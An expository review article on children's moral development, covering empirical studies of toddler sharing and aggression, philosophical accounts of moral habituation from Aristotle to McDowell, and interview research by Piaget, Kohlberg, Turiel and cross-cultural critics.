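# How children acquire moral values through family, community and embodied experience

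## What children have to learn, and the explanations on offer

Moral development is the process by which people form and keep revising their views about how they ought to treat one another. Philosophers have debated it since antiquity, and psychologists have studied it for more than a century. Infants hit, bite and kick their caregivers, yet most grow into children who condemn nearly all violence, as Dahl and Srinivasan point out in *Moral Development* (2026), their entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Researchers disagree about how this change happens.

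An eighteen-month-old boy is playing beside another child and wants the truck she is holding. He pulls it out of her hands, and she cries. This is ordinary behaviour for his age. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* (Hay, Paine and colleagues, 2021) cites pooled observations of 323 toddlers, over 70% of whom tugged at another child's toy at least once, at an average of 3.3 times an hour. Half of them hit or pushed another child, about half as often.

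The boy has several different kinds of things to learn from the episode. First, he has to learn that the grab hurt her, though he felt nothing himself and now has the truck. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, contrasts this with falling off a couch, where the pain alone makes a child wary of doing it again. A child who hits someone feels no such pain and depends on other people's reactions to find out that there is a problem. The boy also has to learn that the grab was wrong, not just that it made her cry. He has to come to care about that, since a child could know both facts and not mind. Finally, he needs something else to do next time, such as asking, offering a swap or waiting, all of which take some language and patience.

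### Four outcomes that come apart

Suppose a researcher meets the boy again two years later and wants to know what he has learned. She could ask him whether grabbing is wrong, which tests his judgement, or watch his face when another child cries, which tests feeling. She could also observe how he behaves with his mother in the room, or leave him alone with the other child and a hidden camera. People call all four outcomes "moral", and studies often conflate them, although a child may do well on one and badly on another. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, divide the adult field along similar lines, into behaviour, judgements, sanctions, emotions and communication. With children, it makes sense to separate supervised from unsupervised behaviour too, because adults supervise so much of what they do.

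An experiment on sharing clearly shows the gap between judgement and behaviour. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave four scented stickers each to 102 children aged three to eight at a Boston museum. They asked some of the children how many stickers they should give to another child, and gave the rest a real chance to share. The three- and four-year-olds said on average that they should give 1.76 stickers, but those who could actually share gave 0.50. Among seven- and eight-year-olds the figures were 2.00 and 1.71, which is no reliable difference. The two averages come from different children, and only 11 of the youngest had the chance to share, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But 70% of those youngest sharers also gave less than they said another child should give. Scores on two tests of self-control did not account for the rise in sharing with age, which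 counts against weak self-control as the explanation. In a second study, young children knew the rule but correctly predicted that they would keep most of the stickers.

Being watched also affects how generous children are. In *Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions* (Leimgruber, Shaw and colleagues, 2012), 32 five-year-olds chose whether a classmate got one sticker or four, and giving four took nothing away from them. They chose four 48% of the time when the classmate was in view and 22% of the time when a board stood between them. They did so 67% of the time when the classmate could see both the chooser and the stickers on offer, and 14% of the time when she could see neither. In *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers* (Fujii, Takagishi and colleagues, 2015), 42 five-year-olds gave more while the experimenter watched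 them than in front of a picture of flowers, but a picture of staring eyes made no difference.

In the sticker experiment with the board, though, an adult sat beside the child throughout, so even the hidden condition doesn't test what children do alone. The older "forbidden toy" experiments come closer. Killen and Smetana's *Origins and Development of Morality* describes how an adult asks a child not to touch a toy and then leaves. But touching the toy hurts nobody, so a child who holds back may have learned little more than obedience.

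### Values, norms and conventions

A moral value is a standing concern, such as fairness or other people's welfare, that guides what a person judges, feels and does. A norm belongs to a group: it is a shared standard of what people in the group ought to do, backed by approval and disapproval. "Don't snatch" is a norm in most playgroups. A convention is a norm that holds only because a group or an authority has adopted it, and the usual example is a dress code. (Whether the line between moral and conventional norms is a real one is a debate in its own right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* covers at length.)

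Internalisation is the process by which a child comes to follow a standard as their own, without supervision or reward. By that definition, a five-year-old who is generous only when the recipient can see her has not internalised a norm of generosity, whatever she says about sharing.

Researchers also disagree about how much "morality" should cover. Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality*, restrict it to norms about others' welfare, rights, fairness and justice. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, starts from a much wider meaning that includes the proper and improper and the virtuous and vicious. Many researchers who compare cultures also count duties to family and kin. The choice affects the debate over where morality comes from. If morality includes everything a community regards as proper, then much of it has to come from the community, almost by definition.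 The narrower meaning leaves more room for the possibility that children work some of it out for themselves.

### A rough timetable

Within hours of birth, babies cry more when they hear another newborn cry. Hay and colleagues cite experiments in which infants distinguished recordings of their own crying from another baby's. This is evidence against the view of psychoanalysts who once took the newborns' response as a sign that infants cannot tell their own distress from anyone else's. By eight to ten months, infants who see a distressed peer show concern in their faces and gestures. They also tend to prefer puppets that help over puppets that hinder, though the replicability of those experiments is now disputed.

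Around their first birthday, infants begin to help. They hand back a dropped pen, put toys away and join in with the laundry. They also begin to hit, sometimes for no visible reason, and hitting becomes more frequent in the first half of the second year before it declines. In Hay and colleagues' study of 321 families in Wales, helping and hitting were not significantly related at eighteen months, based on reports from adults who knew the children, but were negatively correlated by age three. At staged birthday parties with unfamiliar children, however, toddlers who helped more also hit more, probably because both are ways of being sociable.

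By their second birthday, most children sometimes try to comfort a person in distress. By their third, according to Dahl and Srinivasan, they show guilt over their own misbehaviour, protest when a puppet destroys another puppet's property, and judge that hitting is wrong because it hurts. Dahl and Killen put these judgements slightly later, at three to four. Either way, children start helping roughly two to three years before they make clear judgements of right and wrong. Dahl and Killen propose that one-year-olds help because they want to join in, without thinking that helping is good or required. One-year-olds, after all, often keep playing even when helping would take almost no effort.

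After that, children get better at weighing one concern against another. Three- and four-year-olds give the same amount to a rich character and a poor one, while five- and six-year-olds give more to the poor one. Older children accept more exceptions to general principles, and adolescents form views on social inequality and climate change. These ages are approximate and may change as researchers study a broader range of communities, which Dahl and Srinivasan say the field needs to do.

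### Four theories

Nativism is the view that evolution gives infants a specifically moral starting capacity. Its best evidence is that concern for others appears before anyone could have taught children much of it. Nativists can also point out that most children across cultures think unprovoked violence is wrong. Dahl and Srinivasan note that nativists have not usually tried to explain why new generations sometimes reject the morals of their elders. One test of whether a trait is innate is whether it develops without relevant experience, but Dahl and Killen object that no infant lacks such experience, because every baby who survives has been fed and comforted by someone.

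According to socialisation theory, parents and other adults lead children to adopt their culture's values. The theory is supported by how often adults correct small children and by the differences between communities, for example over whether a person may use force to defend their honour. Like nativism, it has difficulty explaining rebellious generations. It also has difficulty explaining why preschoolers typically say that hitting would be wrong even if adults allowed it. Killen and Smetana report a related objection from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, that some children have immoral adults as their models and still arrive at mature moral judgements. Present-day versions of the theory are less vulnerable to this objection because they no longer assume that children absorb values passively.

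Constructivism holds that children work out moral concepts by making sense of their dealings with others. Of the four theories, it best fits the preschoolers' defiance of authority, and it allows for changes in moral views from one generation to the next. Its weak spot is explaining how children form these concepts. Dahl and Killen, who are constructivists, say more research must explain how a wish to join in becomes a judgement about welfare and rights. Vanello (2024), in *What's Wrong with Socialisation?*, defends socialisation against Dahl's criticisms by asking what it could mean for a child to "co-construct" its moral understanding with adults.

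Cultural learning means learning from other people in ways that pass on a group's skills, norms and values. It overlaps with socialisation, but it emphasises the child's readiness to learn from anybody, including other children, while socialisation theory emphasises what adults do. Cultural learning explains well how norms with no obvious purpose survive and why they differ from place to place. It less obviously explains why some judgements about harm are so similar across communities, or why a child would keep following a copied rule when she loses something by it.

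These positions are closer than they sound. Contemporary nativists accept that culture elaborates what is innate, and socialisation theorists no longer try to refute nativism. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which mechanisms contribute most to moral development.

### The candidate mechanisms

The boy might learn something from the episode with the truck through six mechanisms, and a supporter of any of the four theories could accept all six to some degree.

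- Imitation. He copies what he has seen others do with toys. This can work against the parents' aims: as social learning theorists noticed, a parent who punishes hitting by force has also demonstrated the use of force.
- Discipline and talk. Dahl filmed 26 American families at home and found that mothers stepped in about ten times an hour, mostly over mess and danger. Where a mother gave a reason for stopping her child from harming someone, 63% of the time she mentioned the harm to the other person ("That'll hurt your sister"). Discipline that points out to a child how its act affected someone else has a name, induction. Disputes over toys were rare in these homes and Dahl left them out of the analysis, so the figure may not carry over to snatching.
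- Shared practice, meaning chores, games and turn-taking, in which a child does the right thing alongside others before he could say why. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues in this way, by repeatedly acting as a virtuous person would, and the term for it is moral habituation.
- Emotion. The girl's crying may upset him too. Empathy is feeling something like another's emotion because the other feels it, and concern for the other may or may not follow. Guilt and the unpleasantness of an angry parent also belong here.
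- Bodily experience. He has fallen over, and other children have pulled toys out of his hands, so he has something to go on when he sees her cry. Embodiment, the dependence of thought or value on having a body, can refer to bodily feeling, to physical interaction or to the fact that a body can be harmed.
- The child's own reasoning. In the sticker experiment, older children explained their sharing less by what they wanted and more by what was fair, and the change went along with greater sharing. Smith and colleagues concede that other models could account for the same pattern.

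### What different studies can show

Almost any of these mechanisms will look important if a researcher measures only correlations. Parents who punish harshly tend to have more aggressive children, but within ordinary families this correlation fits three explanations. The punishment may make the children aggressive. Parents with a history of antisocial behaviour may also pass on genes that raise the risk of aggression and create the home in which the child grows up, so the correlation could appear even if the punishment itself had no effect. Or difficult children may draw harsher discipline from tired parents.

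Researchers have two main ways of narrowing the choice. One is to change the parenting and measure the effect on the child. Hay and colleagues cite programmes that encouraged warmer engagement between parent and child, reduced hostile exchanges and so lowered the child's risk of behaviour problems, which is fairly good evidence that parenting has some effect. The other is to study twins, to separate genetic influence from the shared environment (the influences that make children raised together alike). In one large twin study of helpful and kind behaviour, the genetic contribution grew after the age of two and the shared environment's contribution shrank.

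Laboratory experiments test causes more directly. If children become less generous when researchers put a board between them, the board caused the change. But experiments are limited in scale, and researchers can learn little about years of family life from a session with stickers. Vanello distinguishes the question of what predicts moral behaviour from the question of how children acquire a concern for morality. A researcher could make progress on the first while learning little about the second.

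Other methods have narrower uses. Interviews reveal a child's judgements and reasons, but not what the child will do. Comparisons of communities show how much development can vary, but communities differ in so many ways that the cause of any one difference is hard to isolate. Clinical cases suggest what happens when an ability, such as responding to another person's fear, is missing or damaged. Philosophical argument can clarify what counts as having a value. A computer model can show that a mechanism can produce a certain result, but evidence from children is needed to tell whether they use it.

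## Philosophical arguments that values are learned by doing

Philosophers in ancient Greece and China argued that children come to care about fairness by acting fairly many times, with guidance. A boy whose parent tells him that snatching a toy truck is unfair may well believe it, but on this view he won't care about fairness until he has practiced it. Later philosophers added accounts of how other people's reactions become a person's conscience, and of what a well-brought-up person can see that someone unfamiliar with the practice can't.

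### Aristotle on practice and pleasure

In *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BCE), Aristotle distinguishes virtues of intellect, which people owe mainly to teaching, from virtues of character such as justice, courage and temperance (moderation in bodily pleasures), which come from habit. He argues that people acquire virtues of character by exercising them, unlike sight, which they have before they use it. Just as people learn to build by building and to play the lyre by playing it, he writes, "we become just by doing just acts".

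Aristotle denies that the virtues are innate. A stone falls by nature, and nobody could train it to rise by throwing it into the air ten thousand times. Training does change people, for better or worse, so nature cannot have fixed their character in that way. But he adds that people are by nature able to acquire the virtues. Present-day nativists could accept much of this.

Practice can also form bad habits. A boy who gets a toy truck every time he grabs it is learning to grab. Playing the lyre likewise produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why learners need teachers.

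Upbringing has to train feelings as well as conduct. Aristotle treats the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act as a sign of character. He calls someone who gladly gives up an indulgence temperate and someone who resents giving it up self-indulgent, though both do the same thing. He agrees with Plato that children should learn from an early age to enjoy and dislike the right things, and by this standard a child who hands back a toy truck but sulks about it still has something to learn.

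### How can anyone act justly before being just?

Aristotle holds that people become just by doing just acts, but he considers the objection that they must already be just to do them, as people who write grammatically are already grammarians. He replies that someone can write a grammatical sentence by luck or at another person's suggestion. Only a person who writes it from her own knowledge of grammar is a grammarian. Virtue requires more than knowledge. To do a just act justly, a person must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and lasting character.

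Suppose a four-year-old divides his biscuits evenly because his father tells him to. He has done a just act, but not in the way a just person would. This solves the logical problem, because nobody has to be just already to do just acts in this weaker sense. But it leaves a causal problem. It isn't obvious how repetition could give the boy a motive he lacked at the start, since however often he shares, he might learn only that sharing keeps his father happy.

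Burnyeat's influential *Aristotle on learning to be good* (1980) starts from Aristotle's remark that students of ethics need a good upbringing, because they must begin from "the that" and can manage at first without "the because". "The that" is the knowledge that certain acts are noble or just, and "the because" is an understanding of why they are. At first, a child takes "the that" on trust. By acting on it under guidance, he discovers that it is true, and the judgement becomes his own. In Burnyeat's example, someone who has practised sharing can say "I have learned that it is just to share my belongings" and mean something that someone who has only been told so cannot. He still can't explain why it is just. That takes practical wisdom, the understanding an adult uses to work out what to do in varied circumstances, and without it he does not yet fully have any of the virtues.

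According to Burnyeat, pleasure connects practice to knowledge. Valuing justice for itself partly means enjoying just action, and people can learn that enjoyment only by acting justly, much as nobody learns to enjoy swimming from a description.

This answer has two weaknesses. Beginners often don't enjoy acting well. The boy wants the truck, so giving it back is unpleasant. If he did enjoy giving it back because it was fair, he would already value fairness, so the enjoyment could not be what taught him to value it. A defender might say that the enjoyment and the valuing develop together. The boy first enjoys the girl's company and the game that resumes once she has her truck, and only later takes pleasure in the fairness. This is plausible, but it goes beyond what Aristotle wrote.

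Aristotle can also be read as giving a harsher account of moral learning. He calls punishment a kind of cure, and near the end of the *Ethics* he remarks that most people obey fear and not shame. On this reading, a child learns at first mostly through pain, by avoiding punishment, and later becomes ashamed of the act itself.

### Xunzi on ritual and desire

The Confucian philosopher Xunzi, who lived in the third century BCE, claims in *Selections From Xunzi* that people love profit from birth and will snatch from one another if they follow that love. In his view, a hungry man who lets an elder eat first acts against his inborn feelings. Xunzi concludes that goodness is a product of human effort, and he compares people to warped wood, which a craftsman has to steam and force into shape.

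Xunzi's claim that human nature is bad is less extreme than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi* explains that by "nature" he means the faculties and desires people have from birth, which he thinks do harm when people act on them without reflection. He wants people to transform these desires rather than get rid of them.

Xunzi thought that people acquire moral values mainly through ritual, which includes both solemn rites and social occasions. At the village wine-drinking ceremony, the host fetches the guest of honour in person while the other guests make their own way. Each participant then toasts the next in order of age, which respects seniority and still includes everyone. People gradually understand the principles behind the ceremony by taking part in it. The three-year mourning period for a parent trains feeling more directly, by giving the bereaved a way to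 express grief that might otherwise disable them. Xunzi thought that ordinary company has a similar influence. People move closer to morality every day without realising it if they have good friends, and further from it if they live among liars.

Many scholars think ritual reshapes a person's desires. Sung argues in *Ritual in the Xunzi* that the root problem is instead the natural self-interest of the heart/mind, which Xunzi considers the seat of both thought and feeling. Ritual corrects this because participants have to set their own interests aside and follow a standard. It also gives them an appropriate way to express their feelings. Children do something similar on a small scale when they queue at a playground.

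Aristotle's causal problem is harder for Xunzi, because Xunzi's beginner seems to have no moral motive. Tang, in *Virtue Through Habituation*, distinguishes goodness, which anyone can practise, from virtue, which includes a love of what is right. Xunzi believed that accumulated goodness becomes virtue. D. C. Lau doubted this, and suspected that a person trained this way would fail when morality demanded a real sacrifice, such as his life. David Nivison proposes that people have a sense of duty that starts out empty and gets its content from ritual. Bryan Van Norden suggests instead that a person can come to approve of morality as the best way of living, and can act on this approval even against his desires. Tang draws on Aristotle to argue that someone with no inner motive for virtue could still begin to acquire it. Nivison and Van Norden both credit the beginner with something besides a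 love of profit, which suggests that practice must build on something already in the learner.

### Other people's reactions and the imagined spectator

David Hume explains how another person's feelings affect a learner in more detail than either of these philosophers. *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) describes sympathy as a sequence of steps. The boy hears the girl crying and infers that she is upset, which gives him an idea of her distress. Because she is close by and resembles him, the idea grows livelier until he is distressed himself. Psychologists would now call this empathy. He can also pick up her opinion of him the same way, so her anger makes him think worse of himself. Hume later argued in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that people who care about their reputation form a habit of looking at themselves as others see them, and that this habit keeps their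 sense of right and wrong alive.

Hume recognised that sympathy is biased towards family, friends and people nearby. He thought that people correct for this by judging from a general point of view that they can share. Otherwise they could hardly discuss anyone's character, since each would praise and blame from a different position.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argues that people sympathise by imagining themselves in the other person's situation. He suggests that someone who grew up entirely alone could no more think about the merits of their own character than about the beauty of their own face, because they would lack the mirror that society provides. In Smith's short account of childhood, parents and nurses put up with a small child's rages but schoolmates do not, so the child learns to lower its anger to a level they will tolerate.

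In time, a person comes to judge himself as an impartial spectator would, someone who understands his situation and takes nobody's side. Smith distinguishes wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. Someone who wants to deserve praise gets no satisfaction from praise he hasn't earned, and can stand by a decision that everyone around him condemns.

The five-year-olds who gave more stickers when a classmate could see them were responding to a real spectator. On Smith's account, they had not yet fully acquired an imagined one, at least when sharing stickers. It is less clear how the imagined spectator becomes impartial when all the real ones are biased, since a child whose companions admire bullying may imagine a spectator who admires it too.

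### Second nature and skill

"Second nature" is a traditional name for what habit adds to the nature people start with. The philosopher John McDowell develops the idea in *Mind and World* (1994). He argues that upbringing initiates a child into a practice of giving and responding to reasons. For example, the child comes to see that a friend's shyness is a reason to be gentle. In McDowell's view, that reason is a real feature of the situation, even though someone without the upbringing would miss it.

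In an earlier essay, *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell argues that no set of rules could capture what a virtuous person knows. Suppose a parent's rules for kindness included comforting anyone who cries. A child who followed this rule mechanically would eventually hug someone who wanted to be left alone. The parent could add an exception, but a child who followed that mechanically would misapply it too. McDowell draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. Even continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 depends on shared training and reactions, because any further rule for how to continue would itself need interpreting. Burnyeat finds a related view in Aristotle, whose learner uses scattered cases to form a general attitude "not reducible to rules or precepts".

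A sceptic could answer McDowell that kind people may follow some regularity too complicated for them to state. His argument doesn't rule out that a psychologist might one day describe much of this regularity. The argument is more convincing as a claim about learning, because a child who memorised that description would not yet know how to be kind.

Francisco Varela, a biologist, reached a similar position through cognitive science. In *Ethical Know-How* (1999), he points out that people do most good things without deliberating, as when someone reaches out a hand to a stranger who trips. Varela calls this ability know-how, and complains that moral philosophers have concentrated on deliberate judgement, which people mostly need when their ready responses fail. He borrows from Mencius, the Confucian whom Xunzi attacked, the idea that people become good by taking responses that come easily in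 some situations and extending them to similar ones. But quick, easy responses aren't necessarily good, since an experienced bully has them too.

In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Julia Annas develops the comparison between virtue and skill by contrasting a pianist with someone driving a familiar route to work. Both act without step-by-step deliberation. The driver follows a routine, but the pianist keeps improving, adapts to new pieces and can explain to a pupil why she plays a passage as she does. Annas thinks virtue is like the piano playing, so learners must understand what they are copying, and must want to do it for themselves and do it better.

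The comparison between virtue and skill is weakest on motivation, as Aristotle saw. A craftsman's product can be good whatever his motives, but a generous act isn't done generously if the giver only wants admiration. Someone skilled at reading other people's distress could use that skill to manipulate them. Practice may well help a child notice what others need, but the child's wish to help for their sake needs a further explanation. Annas accepts that virtue, unlike skill, includes a commitment to what is good.

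### Is habituation only conditioning?

Rationalists object that training produces conformity, and that a moral person has to understand and endorse the reasons for what she does. Immanuel Kant worried that habituation amounts to mechanical training. Some psychologists who describe moral development as a series of stages in reasoning have raised similar objections. On this view, a child might behave perfectly and enjoy it but still be unable to tell a just rule from an unjust one.

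*Practice and Enlightenment*, a comparison of Aristotle and Kant on moral education, defends Aristotle against Kant's charge. Writing on Aristotle, Sorabji explains that habituation is not mindless, because learners have to assess each situation and see what it calls for. This seems true of sharing. A child can't practise it without noticing who has nothing, who had a turn earlier and who cares most about the toy, and the answers vary from day to day.

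Habituation theorists also argue that reflection has to start from concerns a person already has. Someone who has never minded unfairness has little to reflect on, and an argument against it may leave him unmoved. Aristotle compares people who study ethics without practising it to patients who listen carefully to a doctor but do nothing he orders. McDowell adds that people can criticise some of their values while relying on others, as sailors might repair a ship at sea. For example, a girl who has learned to share fairly with her brothers may ask why the family's servants get so little.

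These replies work well against the charge of mindlessness, but they are less effective when a community has bad values. A child who grew up in a slaveholding household could learn to take pleasure in arrangements that everyone around him called just, and nothing in the account guarantees that he would ever question them. Reflection doesn't guarantee it either, since Aristotle defended slavery despite having thought harder about justice than almost anyone of his time.

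### Which claims need evidence from children

Aristotle's distinction between doing a just act and doing it justly would hold whatever psychologists discovered, and it gives them a good reason not to treat supervised sharing as proof that a child is fair. His reply to the puzzle shows that people can learn justice by practice without contradiction, but not that children actually learn it that way. He cites lawgivers' attempts to make citizens good by forming their habits as confirmation, but these are mainly evidence of what lawgivers believed.

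To test whether practice produces the motive, researchers could assign some children to months of guided sharing and others to lessons about sharing, then compare what the two groups did when nobody was watching. They would also need to track whether children began to enjoy sharing before they shared unsupervised, as one would expect from Burnyeat's reading, or only afterwards. Adam Smith's claim about schoolmates is also testable, because children differ in how much time they spend with peers. McDowell's view is harder to test, although patients with early brain damage may help show whether a person can grasp moral reasons without the usual feelings.

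The Boston sticker experiment partly fits the habituation account, since its youngest children resemble learners who have "the that" only on trust, accepting that an action is right because others have told them so. Years of practice could explain why older children act on what they say, but so could better reasoning or maturation, and comparing children by age cannot separate these explanations.

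## Interviews with children about rules, harm and authority

Adam Smith believed that children learn from schoolmates what indulgent parents fail to teach them. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget reached a related conclusion by questioning children. His 1932 book *The Moral Judgment of the Child* reports conversations with many pupils from schools in Geneva and Neuchâtel. Later psychologists kept using interviews but dropped many of his conclusions.

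### Marbles and broken cups

Piaget studied the game of marbles because children run it themselves. He asked them to explain the rules, then to make up a new one and say whether it would be a real rule. Ben, a ten-year-old quoted on the education website MoralEdK12, rejected an invented rule "because it's outside of the rules". It didn't seem to occur to him that the players could adopt it by agreeing to it.

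Piaget traced this attitude to the way children first encounter rules. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* he argues that a small child sees even a sensible rule as external when an adult imposes it by authority alone. He called the resulting outlook heteronomous, meaning that the child equates doing right with obeying. In his account, children become autonomous by about eight to ten and understand rules as something people can work out together.

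Piaget concluded that cooperation among equals leads children to moral autonomy and that parental authority tends to hold it back. Two children who both want the same marble have to bargain, because neither can settle the matter by giving an order, as a parent could. Killen and Smetana call Piaget's thesis radical even today, since most people assume that parents teach children morality.

Piaget also told children pairs of stories. In one pair, a boy breaks fifteen cups by accident, and another boy breaks one cup while trying to sneak some jam. Piaget asked which boy was naughtier, and why. According to the textbook section *Moral Judgment*, children under six typically chose the boy who broke fifteen cups, while older children chose the boy who was sneaking jam. Piaget took this as a shift from judging by damage to judging by intention.

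Piaget's stories make young children look less perceptive than they may be. The boy who means no harm always does more damage, so a child who notices the intention but gives more weight to the damage gives the same answer as a child who hasn't noticed the intention. Proft and Rakoczy (2018) put the first signs of sensitivity to intention at around preschool age. Killen and Smetana also reject Piaget's account of early obedience, because young children don't judge acts only by what authorities say and parents negotiate as well as command. Piaget was right that peers matter, especially friends, but that is a much weaker point than his claim that they matter more than parents.

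### Kohlberg's dilemmas

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended the interviews to adolescents. Crain (1985) explains why in *Theories of Development*. Piaget had found changes in moral judgement between the ages of ten and twelve, when children are just beginning to reason abstractly. Abstract reasoning keeps developing until at least sixteen, so moral reasoning might too.

Kohlberg began with a core sample of 72 boys. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz has a dying wife and cannot afford the drug that might save her, because the pharmacist charges too much for it. Should he steal it? Kohlberg was less interested in the decision than in the reasons, so a boy who said yes and a boy who said no could be at the same stage. He described six stages in three levels:

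- Preconventional. At stage 1 a child thinks about punishment (Heinz would go to prison). At stage 2 he thinks about what each person stands to gain.
- Conventional. At stage 3 he wants to be a good person in the eyes of those close to him, as a good husband would be. At stage 4 he thinks about law and social order.
- Postconventional. At stage 5 he asks which laws and rights a society ought to agree on. At stage 6 he appeals to universal principles of justice, which may override the law.

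Anne Colby and colleagues followed boys from the original study into adulthood and published the results in 1983. *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a graph based on their data, shows reasoning at stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence. Stage 3 rose and then fell, and stage 4 rose steadily into young adulthood. Stage 5 also increased but remained uncommon.

These averages fit Kohlberg's claim that everyone goes through the stages in the same order without skipping any. They can't establish it alone, because a group's averages could move in sequence while individuals mixed stages or jumped between them. Killen and Smetana judge that extensive research has not confirmed the fixed sequence. Nancy Eisenberg also found stages in how children reason about helping others, but she allowed that a person may reason at different levels in different situations.

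Critics also questioned whether Kohlberg's stages describe moral development in all cultures. *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct* cites a review of 75 studies in 23 countries, which found evidence that the first four stages may be universal. This finding does not cover the two highest stages, which most resemble Western political philosophy. Some researchers object that Kohlberg concentrated on justice and individual rights and neglected interdependence and social harmony. A villager who settles a dispute by asking what will keep two families on good terms might therefore score low, even if the answer is well thought out.

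Carol Gilligan made a similar objection about gender in 1982. Kohlberg had built his theory on interviews with boys, and she argued that girls and women more often reason about care and responsibility in relationships, and that his stages undervalued this reasoning. Later studies found that both sexes reason about justice and care, with few systematic differences between them. But Gilligan's criticism persuaded researchers to include care in their definitions of morality.

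Another difficulty is that a boy can reason well about the Heinz dilemma and still steal from a shop. Kohlberg's interviews measured how boys argued about a stranger's problem when they had nothing at stake themselves.

### What if there were no rule?

Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, suspected that young children already distinguish moral rules from conventions, and he needed a way to test this without using either word. He borrowed from moral philosophers the ideas that a moral requirement applies to everyone in similar circumstances and that no institution can cancel it. He turned these ideas into questions that a small child could answer, and from the mid-1970s he and his collaborators, including Judith Smetana, asked children these questions in many studies.

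The interviewer describes a familiar misdeed and asks whether it is all right. She then changes the circumstances one at a time and asks again. With a child who hits another child, and a child who wears pyjamas to school, the typical answers run like this:

| Question | Hitting | Pyjamas at school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it all right to do this? | No | No |
| What if the school had no rule against it? | Still wrong | Then it's all right |
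| What if the teacher said it was allowed? | Still wrong | Then it's all right |
| What about a school in another country? | Wrong there too | It could be all right there |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts the other child | People are supposed to wear proper clothes |

The first question alone would not have distinguished the two acts. Turiel's group call the next three criterion judgements. The group classify a child as seeing an act as a moral matter if she says it is wrong wherever it happens, even if the authorities permit it. The last question checks whether her reasons fit that classification. Interviewers often also ask how much punishment the act deserves, but they don't use the answer to sort acts, since people punish breaches of both kinds of rule.

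Most children show this pattern by their fourth birthday, and many show it earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the results an overwhelming victory for Turiel over Piaget and Kohlberg. A four-year-old who says that hitting would be wrong even with the teacher's permission must mean more by "wrong" than that adults forbid or punish it. The difference in how children judge moral and conventional rules is less clear-cut than the table suggests, though. It is moderate on average and grows through childhood. Some very young children know that a teacher can permit an act but don't yet understand that people can change the rule.

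Turiel, Smetana and Larry Nucci developed social domain theory from these findings. According to the theory, children from an early age think in different ways about morality, social conventions and personal matters, such as their choice of friends. Kohlberg described these concerns as developing one after another, but in domain theory they exist side by side, and children learn to weigh them when they conflict.

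Children may count fewer things as moral than researchers do. Turiel's group treats fairness as a moral matter, along with harm and rights. Yucel, Drell and colleagues (2022), in *Young children do not perceive distributional fairness as a moral norm*, tested whether children see the fair sharing of resources this way, and found that American children may not equate unfair shares with physical harm even in middle childhood. So a child who firmly condemns hitting may be less strict about how stickers are shared.

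Some researchers also doubt that the answers always go together. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) note that earlier studies had linked harmful acts with a "signature pattern" of responses, but argue that the pattern does not hold for cases from outside the schoolyard. In later work by Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues, people judged harmful acts less bad if the acts had happened long ago or far away.

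### Fish, haircuts and family dogs

In 1987, the anthropologist Richard Shweder, with Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller, challenged Turiel's theory by comparing two communities. They interviewed orthodox Hindus living around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. They asked about food, dress, forms of address, funeral rites and many other topics.

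Both groups thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a dog sleeping on the road. The Americans saw nothing wrong with a son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, or with a widow who eats fish several times a week. The Indian participants considered both acts serious offences, and their answers to questions like Turiel's suggested that they saw both as moral matters. Almost nothing in the Indian interviews looked like mere convention. Shweder concluded that morality in many societies extends well beyond harm, injustice and rights. He later distinguished three kinds of moral concern, which the textbook chapter *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development* lists as autonomy, community (duty, hierarchy and mutual dependence) and divinity (the sacred and the natural order).

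Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Indian participants believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite, and that acting on it would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. Anyone who believed these things would have an ordinary harm-based reason to object to the meals.

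This reply works well for the widow and the son, but if researchers can always assume that people believe in some hidden harm, no finding could count against the theory. In 1993, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, tried to address this problem by writing stories about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as a family eating its pet dog after a car has killed it. They asked participants directly whether anyone was hurt.

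People in Recife, a poorer city in northern Brazil, were more likely to treat such acts as moral offences than people in Philadelphia. People in Porto Alegre, a wealthier Brazilian city, fell in between. But social class made a bigger difference than city. In all three cities, people of lower socioeconomic status moralised more than people of higher status, so the results don't fit a simple contrast between Western and non-Western morality.

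Haidt's interview differed somewhat from Turiel's. It asked whether the custom would be wrong in another country and whether the person should be stopped or punished. Turiel's group don't accept the question about stopping or punishing as a test of a moral judgement. Haidt's interview also did not ask whether an authority could permit the act. Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues corrected this in 2016 and 2020 with questions much closer to Turiel's. They asked about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. For many of the acts that participants called harmless, their answers still fit the moral pattern.

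Turiel had found a similar result in 1991, when American students judged incest wrong in any country, whatever its laws, usually without mentioning harm. He and his colleagues chose to reserve the word "moral" for clearer cases. That choice is legitimate, but it makes part of the dispute a disagreement about what "moral" means.

Edward Royzman and colleagues have defended a version of Turiel's view. In a 2014 experiment, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking more often said that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. Some people who appear to moralise a harmless act may therefore have trouble imagining a world with different rules. Royzman's group suggested that this could explain the class differences Haidt found, but they never compared people of different classes, so the suggestion remains speculative.

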